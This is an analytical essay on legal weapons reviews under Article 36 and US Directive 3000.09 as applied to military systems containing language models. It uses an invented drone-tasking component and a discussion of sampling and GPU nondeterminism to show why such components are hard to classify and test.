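# Legal weapons review of systems that contain language models

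## What a weapons review is and how a language model produces its output

A legal weapons review is a state's assessment of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, made before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The usual legal basis is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The practice developed around bullets, mines and missiles, whose behaviour engineers can establish fairly well on a test range. Armed forces now also use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by drawing from probabilities, so the same request can give two different answers, and the user may replace the model within months. Whether the existing procedure is adequate for such software depends on what a reviewer has to find out and how the software works.

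### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds that state, would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Roughly, a weapon is an instrument of attack, a means is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the way forces use either. Lawyers disagree about how far these terms cover software. The article does not prescribe a procedure for the review. Much of the common understanding of how to conduct one comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, and especially from its non-binding *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006).

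The duty to review a weapon arises at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. Study covers conception and early research, development covers prototypes and their testing, and acquisition includes buying a finished product off the shelf. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) takes adoption to mean entry into service, and thinks that a review at the study stage can be light and that one at adoption can be short if earlier reviews went well. A state that builds its own weapons should review them before it signs the production contract, and a state that buys them should do so before it signs the purchase contract. The buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another state's review. One reason to start early is that a state that finds a design unlawful at the outset avoids paying for years of development.

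Language models do not fit this sequence well, because companies usually train them for general use rather than for weapons. Buchan argues that when a state develops surveillance software for its police, the duty to review begins once the state determines that the software has a military application. By the same reasoning, an army begins to "study" a commercial model when it starts to examine the model for use in targeting, whatever purpose the company trained it for.

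Each state chooses its own reviewers. Some have standing committees, and others leave the work to a single official. The ICRC sees an advantage in committees because a review requires legal, military, medical, technical and environmental knowledge. A battlefield commander with a legal adviser could in principle conduct a review, but Buchan doubts that this would work for artificial intelligence, because the commander may lack both technical knowledge and a way to reach the engineers. Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that private companies hold much of the information that a reviewer of such systems needs, and that trade secrets or fear of liability may keep them from sharing it.

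Once it is clear that Article 36 applies, the reviewer looks for a rule that bans or restricts this particular kind of weapon. Such rules cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and bullets that expand in the body, among others. A language model component is a part of a weapon system, or of the chain leading to an attack, whose output is text or commands generated by a language model. None of the instruments in the ICRC's list concerns software that generates text, so the reviewer of such a component can move on quickly to the general rules, which apply to every weapon.

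The bans on weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and on weapons whose expected harm to the environment is widespread, long-term and severe, have little bearing on text, because those effects come from the munition. Two other rules matter more. Forces may not use an indiscriminate weapon, which is one that they cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Under the rule of proportionality, they also may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.

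Proportionality depends on circumstances, and a commander normally judges it at the time of an attack. The reviewer must decide earlier whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations, and under what conditions. This decision requires evidence. The ICRC lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates, among the things to examine, and recommends that the reviewer have the power to order tests. A language model creates a problem for the lawyer because it may introduce targeting errors, and somebody has to measure how often it does.

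If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC adds a last step: the reviewer should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. This is known as the Martens clause and goes back to the Hague Convention of 1899. Buchan argues that state practice does not support treating the clause as a separate test, and he would use it only to help interpret other rules. The disagreement matters most for weapons that select human targets on their own.

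### Normal or expected use, and the possible findings

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use", because no reviewer could examine every possible use. It adds that a state "is not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses". Soldiers can use almost any weapon against civilians, and hardly any weapon would pass review if that possibility counted against it.

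The line between normal use and misuse is harder to draw for a language model than for a rifle. An operator who deliberately orders a strike on a hospital misuses the system, and the reviewer need not have planned for that. But an operator may also be tired, abbreviate, misspell the name of a village, or word an order in a way that nobody tried in testing. People do write orders this way, so these inputs seem to belong to normal use, and a language model may respond differently to each of them. A change in output when someone rewords or reformats an input without changing its meaning is called prompt sensitivity. Because of it, limiting the review to normal use saves the reviewer less work than one might expect.

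A review can find a weapon prohibited, lawful, or lawful with certain restrictions. Marie Van Hoofstat, a legal adviser at the Belgian defence ministry, described these outcomes in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, an account of a 2016 round table in Sanremo. The restrictions go into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. The reviewer can also demand changes to the weapon before approving it. If the review finds the weapon prohibited outright, the ICRC holds that its development or acquisition should stop.

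The middle finding will probably be the most common one for artificial intelligence. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun which, in tests, distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions. This works because commanders can see the speed, ground and weather. It is less clear what the checklist should contain when a particular wording causes the failure.

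### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both review weapons anyway. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that, as a matter of policy, an authorised attorney reviews each intended acquisition of a weapon or weapon system. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations for these reviews. The policy does not specifically require review of new methods of warfare, although an attorney reviewing a weapon will often consider any new method suggested for it. Israel has called legal reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare but, as Buchan notes, has not called them a customary obligation.

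A department can rewrite its own policy. Most of the public evidence on language models in war comes from the United States, so it matters whether American weapons reviews have a firmer basis than policy.

One candidate is customary international law, which binds states without a treaty where a general practice is accompanied by a belief that the law requires it. Buchan cites the Protocol's very wide ratification and an earlier duty of review in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as evidence of a customary duty. But the claim that such a duty exists is hard to defend. Fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, so most parties to the Protocol probably ignore their duty to do so. And when nearly every state belongs to a treaty, the conduct of the few outside it is especially important evidence of whether the rule exists independently of the treaty. Of the states outside the Protocol,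 only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews, and the United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law".

The ICRC also argues, more simply, that states may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this ban seriously must check its weapons first. Checking is clearly prudent, but the argument doesn't establish a legal duty to do it, because a state that reviewed none of its weapons and happened to field only lawful ones would not have broken the ban.

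Some argue that Common Article 1 closes that gap. This article, identical in all four Geneva Conventions, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and supporters of the argument read it as a duty to take reasonable steps against violations, including reviews. Goussac and Liivoja find the argument especially useful for artificial intelligence because the article's wording is not confined to new weapons, means or methods, or to the time before use. It could therefore cover software that fits none of the three categories or that changes after forces have fielded it. Buchan accepts that Common Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but considers the duty much narrower than the one in Article 36. On Buchan's reading, the duty does not begin at the study stage and covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas Article 36 covers all the international law that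 binds the state. The two positions are compatible, and if both are right, the United States has a legal duty to check a language model component before using it in an attack, and perhaps again when the component changes, but not while a laboratory is still experimenting. The United States still describes its own reviews as policy.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare place name may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then selects one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the text is complete.

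The selection is usually a random draw. Sampling means choosing each next piece of text at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns, and temperature is the setting that makes this draw more or less random. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature increases the differences between the tokens' scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often, while a high temperature reduces those differences. The formula does not apply at a temperature of zero, and the software instead picks the most likely token every time.

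Suppose that a model has to turn the order "Find the rocket launcher near the bridge and destroy it" into a form with fixed fields, and has reached the field for the type of target. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that each possible entry is a single token, and that at temperature 1 the model gives "rocket launcher" a probability of 90 per cent, "vehicle" 8 and "truck" 2. (The numbers are made up.) The formula then gives the following chances at other temperatures:

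| Temperature | "rocket launcher" | "vehicle" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |

At temperature 1, the operator can send the same order twice and get a task to destroy a rocket launcher the first time and a task to destroy a vehicle the second. A rocket launcher can be described as a vehicle, so the second task makes some sense, but it also covers every family car near the bridge.

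Setting the temperature to zero does not ensure a correct output. It removes the random draw, but the most likely token may still be wrong, and real systems can vary even at that setting. Suppose the operator writes "Take out the launcher by the bridge" instead, and the new wording shifts the probabilities to 45 per cent for "rocket launcher" and 50 per cent for "vehicle". The form is then wrong about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature zero.

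Small chances of error also add up over a long output. If a form has 20 fields and each has a 99 per cent chance of coming out as intended, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one form in five would therefore contain at least one deviation, though many deviations would do no harm. Independence is a simplification, since each token becomes part of the input for the next and one odd choice can lead to others.

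The probabilities depend on everything in the input, which engineers call the context. The operator's order may be a small part of it. Developers put standing instructions before the order, such as a description of the task and the permitted values for each field, and the software may add reference data, earlier messages, or results from connected tools such as a map search. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, so a change in the standing instructions or in a map entry can alter the response even when the order stays the same. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. A component's configuration is the weights, instructions, settings, reference data, connected tools, serving software and hardware that together determine how it behaves.

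Buchan raises the common worry that artificial intelligence systems that keep learning in use can develop behaviour that no test revealed. A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed between releases, so the model does not change in this way. Its outputs vary because of random sampling, differences in context, and replacement of the model itself. Buchan also warns that developers often cannot explain why such a system acts as it does. This applies fully to language models, so developers may not know why a model did well in testing.

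### Where armed forces use language models

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Much of what Maven does needs no language model. Separate computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite and drone images, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike them. Language models appear to let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary language, including questions about documents they have uploaded. The models also appear able to look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said they also help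 analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

The United States used Maven in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the system helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's language model at the time was Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists based on damage reports.

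It is less certain how much of this the language model itself did. Two sources told CBS News that US forces had used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not disclosed exactly how. Officials quoted in TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* described it summarising dense reports and supporting planning and coordination. The Wall Street Journal's report, as relayed in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), lists intelligence assessments but also target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Anthropic's own list, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), includes intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The claim that Claude was used inside Maven is also partly an inference from earlier deployments, as The Soufan Center (2026) made clear at the time. Claude's use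 for analysis and planning support is well attested, but the evidence for its role in choosing targets consists of press reporting and descriptions of what the combined system could do.

No public evidence links a particular unlawful strike to a language model. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare says it is unclear whether artificial intelligence played any role, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. The case still shows how much a strike depends on reference data, which are also part of a language model's context.

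A contract dispute then led to the replacement of the models in Maven, a targeting system, in the middle of a war, and users noticed the difference. This matters to anyone who has to review such a system. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected that it would take more than a month even to start the move away from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By June, a senior Pentagon official had asserted that xAI's model Grok had been used in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). In September, the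 under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Other material concerns plans, or uses far from any weapon. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the plan from the same screen. The workflow was notional and included functions that the company still intended to build. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on July 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. They paid Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for prototypes, with applications from logistics to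 "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks, but the contracts list purposes and do not show how the tools have been used. The portal described in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) is a general-purpose service for the department's staff.

None of these accounts describes a language model going further and sending commands to drones. The closest is an example that Palantir published in March 2026, in which a language model assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The example doesn't include any orders being sent back to the drones.

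### The tasking component

A reviewer's problems are easiest to follow in a case that runs in that other direction. In this invented case, a language model called the tasking component turns an operator's order into a machine-readable task for armed drones, and the operator then confirms the task. No army is known to use such a component in this form.

The operator types the order, or speaks it for other software to transcribe. The component adds its standing instructions, a current map with place names, the positions of friendly forces, a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and the state of the available drones. From this, the language model generates a form with fixed fields for the search area, the type of target, the time window, the number of drones, any zones to avoid, and whether the drones may attack or should only observe and report. A conventional program then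 checks that every field has a permitted value. It would reject a misspelled target type but accept "vehicle", which is a permitted value.

The operator then sees the area on a map, with the other fields beside it, and can confirm, correct or reject the task. The drones receive nothing until the operator confirms. After that, the language model plays no part. Ordinary flight software takes the drones to the area, and onboard image recognition looks for objects that match the target type. If the order was to destroy the rocket launcher near the bridge but the form lists the target type as "vehicle", an operator who knows the order could still glance at the map and confirm, and the drones would then search for vehicles.

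## Deciding whether the component must be reviewed, and under which rules

Before anyone tests the tasking component, somebody has to decide whether it needs a legal weapons review. That depends on where the component sits in the chain leading to an attack, and on the state, because American policy covers fewer things than Article 36 does. The United States also has a directive on autonomy in weapons, which determines whether senior officials must approve a system in addition to the lawyers.

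### Weapon, means or method

A weapon is an instrument of attack, and Buchan notes that the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A language model alone is not a weapon in this sense, because text on a screen injures nobody. Some states also count virtual harm, such as deleting data, so for them a model that disables enemy networks could be a weapon by itself. In practice, however, states review whole weapon systems, and the tasking component may be part of one.

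Under a test the Netherlands and Switzerland set out in 2017, a part belongs to a weapon system if it is an "integral element" of it. If an army buys a targeting sensor and installs it as a critical component of a missile system, the reviewer of the missile has to consider the sensor too. Buchan applies the same test to software that is critical to enabling an attack. The tasking component clearly passes if the drones can receive tasks only through it. If the operator can also fill in the form by hand, the component looks more like a convenience. However, units that have the component will probably stop doing so, and a reviewer should therefore give the manual option little weight.

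Buchan's own example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system. It detects incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, decides when to intercept them and steers the interceptor. Buchan regards all of this as one weapon system because an uninterrupted chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it. The tasking component's chain pauses until the operator confirms the task. It makes more sense to ask whether the component is critical than to require an uninterrupted chain, which would exclude the language model from the weapon system. The drones depend on the form just as much with or without the pause. Similarly, a missile's targeting sensor is surely part of the missile system even when a human gunner decides to fire.

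For a party to the Protocol, it matters little whether the software is part of the weapon system, because software outside the system will often have a direct enough effect on the force's ability to attack to be a means of warfare. Boulanin and Verbruggen, whom Buchan quotes, give the working rule that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting.

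Buchan applies this rule to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the suggestions of Lavender and Gospel, and intelligence officers make the final decisions. Buchan concludes that all three systems are nonetheless means of warfare because they help people identify what to attack. This argument does not depend on the type of software, so a language model that proposes targets to an analyst also needs a review, even if it never sends anything to a weapon.

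The limits of this category are less clear. Buchan leaves out systems that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate. But intelligence maps failed to show the school in Minab, and a language model that updates a list of protected sites plainly processes information used in targeting, even if the army calls it a mapping tool. Taken literally, though, the working rule would also cover weather forecasts. To exclude them, reviewers have to rely on the word "direct" in the definition of a means, which is imprecise.

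Methods of warfare are general practices, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, rather than one unit's particular techniques. An army that routinely passed its drone orders through a language model might therefore have adopted a new method. Klonowska concludes that decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare, so they need a review.

These distinctions matter much more in the United States, where the policy requires legal reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. It does not require review of a targeting assistant that counts as a means of warfare but not as part of a weapon system. Buchan quotes an especially narrow definition from a 1979 Army regulation, which limited weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Neither a targeting sensor nor the tasking component would meet that definition.

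### Reviewing functions instead of categories

Goussac and Liivoja would put less weight on the categories. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they warn that a narrow, legalistic approach to whether a review is required may make reviews less useful. They point instead to the functional approach of Damian Copeland, another weapons review specialist. Under this approach, the reviewer lists what a system does, identifies which of those functions international law regulates, and assesses whether forces can comply with that law when using the system.

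The functional approach suits general-purpose software. Suppose staff at a headquarters use one language model assistant to write leave rosters, translate intercepted messages and rank buildings for attack. The assistant is hard to classify as a whole because it is a means of warfare in only some of these uses. This approach requires a review of the ranking, and of the translation if it helps to establish that a target is military, but not of the roster writing. The reviewer would also consider more law than usual, including the duty to take precautions in attack and, for some systems, human rights law or the law of the sea.

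However, the approach has weaker legal backing. If a regulated function involves no weapon, means or method, the duty to review it must come from outside Article 36, for example from Common Article 1 or national policy. Goussac and Liivoja present the approach as an option for states, and still consider the wording of Article 36 a useful guide. It may also be hard to keep the list of functions complete, because staff can find a new use for a general assistant at any time.

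In the cases that matter most, the two approaches lead to the same result. Buchan even cites an article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support of treating targeting-support systems as means of warfare. A party to the Protocol would have to review the tasking component under either approach. For the United States, however, the functional approach would extend review to targeting assistants that the present policy leaves out.

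### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomy in 2012, and the latest public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flow chart for officials and a working group to advise them, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. It remains autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over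 which targets are selected.

A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. Homing missiles that find their target after launch can still be semi-autonomous, but only if operating procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the targets the operator selected.

The definition of an autonomous system depends on what the system can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous system depends on what it is intended to do. A system that could choose its own targets, but that the army intends to use only against targets that an operator chooses, seems to fit both. Whether it needs the extra approvals depends on its intended use. That rule is reasonable for a missile, whose designers chose its functions one by one, but it is a weaker safeguard for a language model,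 which can often do things that nobody designed it to do.

Neither definition requires a human to approve every attack, although many people believe that the directive does. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* asserts that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". An Army colonel made a similar claim in 2021, which CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called wrong. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets. So the operator's confirmation in the tasking component is a design choice, and a later version of the component could drop it without automatically breaching the directive.

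### Exclusions, exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a language model that attacks computer networks, however autonomous the model is. It also may not cover an unarmed surveillance drone that picks targets for an armed aircraft, unless the two together count as one weapon system. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Department of Defense's dictionary, which creates the same difficulty for a targeting assistant as arose under the American policy on legal reviews.

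Autonomous weapons that the directive covers generally need senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

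Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels under the same conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

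A drone strike on a rocket launcher near a bridge is kinetic and is not local defence, so the tasking component can avoid senior review only if the weapon is semi-autonomous. Even then, the rest of the directive would apply, including its requirements for testing and a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the approvals and their guidelines but does not mention the separate provisions on testing and legal review, so on a plain reading those remain in force. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, though the department may add a classified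 annex.

### The June 2026 order and the status of the 2023 text

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on artificial intelligence in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires an annual review of the directive. There appears to be no reliable public report that the department issued a new text or missed the deadline.

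It is therefore uncertain whether the 2023 text is still in force in December 2026. Basumallik and colleagues note that an earlier defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change. That briefing would not make the change public, so it could go unnoticed for a while. The department has also said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 definitions remain the best available basis for classifying a weapon, but a reviewer should check for a newer text first.

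The order itself did not change the directive's definitions or exemptions. It replaced a presidential memorandum on the subject and set four aims: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies are to make the most advanced models available "without delay", adapt commercial and open-source products, and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. They had 120 days to update their procurement so that they can bring in new models quickly from several suppliers, which makes frequent replacement of models official policy.

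Other parts of the order could help a reviewer. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify a system that forces depend on. If agencies enforce this, a supplier could not secretly change a model that has passed review. The order also calls for standard testing methods and a classified annex, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It requires systems to comply with applicable law but does not mention legal weapons reviews.

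A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked about autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and, separately, targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Asking separately about recommendations is sensible, because a bad one can lead to deaths even if the directive doesn't cover the software that made it.

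Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would require the existing senior review by law. It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that safeguards were still under consideration in late October.

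### Proposals to change the definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that directs many drones at once. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one. They favour faster adoption of autonomy, so they are not proposing this definition to restrict it.

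The change would make it harder to claim that command software is outside the directive because it carries no explosives. The change alone would not make the tasking component count as autonomous, because the new definition still depends on the absence of human intervention. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That scope is much broader than their definition and could include software that only drafts summaries for a human to read. The department would have to choose between the definition and the broader scope.

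Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update over a complete rewrite, but sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. For a language model, it might be enough to add a rule on what an operator must see and decide before a confirmation counts as selecting a target. The 2023 text has no such rule.

### Has the operator selected the target?

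Three variants of the tasking component show why such a rule would help. The first drafts a summary of drone reports, and the operator then chooses a target and enters it by hand. The second converts a target the operator has named into coordinates. The third receives a general description, such as "air defence vehicles east of the river", and picks the targets. The third variant has two rows in the table because its classification depends on what the operator confirms.

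| Variant | Has the operator selected the target? | Under Article 36 | Under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a summary | Yes, but perhaps on bad information | Means of warfare, if forces use the summary for targeting | Probably outside the directive |
| Converts a named target into coordinates | Yes, if the name fits only one object | Part of a weapon system | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
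| Picks targets, and the operator chooses among them one by one | Yes | Part of a weapon system | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Picks targets, and the operator confirms only a type and an area | No | Part of a weapon system | Autonomous, senior review needed |

The summary variant is the easiest to overlook. Suppose one of the reports mentions that a former barracks is now a school, and the model leaves this out. The operator still selects the building freely, and the directive does not apply because the summary tool is not a weapon system. American policy would probably not require a legal review of the tool either. A party to the Protocol that follows Buchan would have to review it, and the functional approach would also require a review.

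In the coordinates variant, an operator who orders an attack on "the launcher in the picture I have just marked" has clearly selected the target. An order to attack "the launcher near the bridge" is ambiguous if there are two launchers or two bridges. The model will probably still produce one set of coordinates, thereby choosing which object the drones will attack. The weapon is still formally semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on intention and the directive would treat a strike on the wrong launcher as an unintended engagement. But if operators often write ambiguous orders, the model often selects the target in normal use. The component could avoid this by asking the operator which launcher to attack.

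The variant that works from a general description is semi-autonomous if it only presents candidates, because the directive expressly allows software to show potential targets to an operator. Its status is much less clear if the screen shows 30 vehicles and a single button confirms them all, since the operator has formally approved each target but may have looked at none of them. The directive does not settle whether pressing the button counts as selecting the targets, but the better view is that an operator who had no realistic chance to reject any particular vehicle has not kept control over the decision to select.

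The original tasking component, which sends the drones a target type and a search area, is close to the last row of the table. The order "Find the rocket launcher near the bridge and destroy it" refers to one object, but the drones receive only "rocket launcher" and an area. If the operator knows where the launcher is and the area is small enough to contain no other rocket launcher, the drones resemble a homing missile, and the weapon could be semi-autonomous. If the area covers half a district, the drones choose which launcher to attack, and the weapon is autonomous.

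A mistake by the model can have the same effect as a larger area. If the model enters "vehicle" on the form instead of "rocket launcher", the same small area may contain a dozen matching objects, and the operator has selected none of them in particular. So an official who classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from senior review, is relying on the language model to enter the target type correctly.

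## Fixing what is under review so that results can be reproduced

Only testing can show how often the language model enters the wrong target type, and a test result applies only to the exact configuration the engineers ran. A reviewer who writes only "the model" in the file, or even a product name and version number, has not identified that configuration.

### What can change under the same name

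*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of the same models on different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a language model's computing. One model, Llama 3.2, came with a template that inserts the current date into its standing instructions. When a series of tests happened to run past midnight, the instructions changed, and this alone made the outputs differ on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. Nobody had changed the weights or settings, and the difference at first looked like a hardware effect.

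Every part of a configuration can change in this way while the product name stays the same. The examples below are invented, but such software commonly changes in all of these ways.

| Part | What changes | Possible effect on the tasking component |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier compresses the model to save memory | The probabilities shift for every order |
| Instructions | Someone rewrites the description of the target types | "Vehicle" becomes likelier for a rocket launcher |
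| Settings | The temperature goes from 0 to 1 | The same order starts to produce different forms |
| Reference data | A map update adds a second bridge | The search area moves to the wrong bridge |
| Connected tools | The map search lists its results in a new order | The model picks a different village of the same name |
| Serving software | An update rearranges the arithmetic | Nearly tied target types swap places |
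| Hardware | A unit installs another type of GPU | Nearly tied target types swap places |

The last two rows are the least intuitive, because neither the software that runs the model nor the chip is supposed to affect the answer.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the same input often gives different outputs even without random sampling.

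Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

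A GPU divides long sums among many processing units, in a way that depends on how much other work it has. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a row of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the GPU may give half the row to each of two units, which compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ separately before combining them. If it contains four requests, the units are already busy, so a single unit adds the whole row from left to right. Both methods are correct, but they round differently.

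The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the operator can neither see nor control. The other requests usually affect only the rounding. But a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next one. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which was enough to put a competitor first. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverge. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests run alone with the same requests run in changing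 batches. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens but hardly matched after the first difference.

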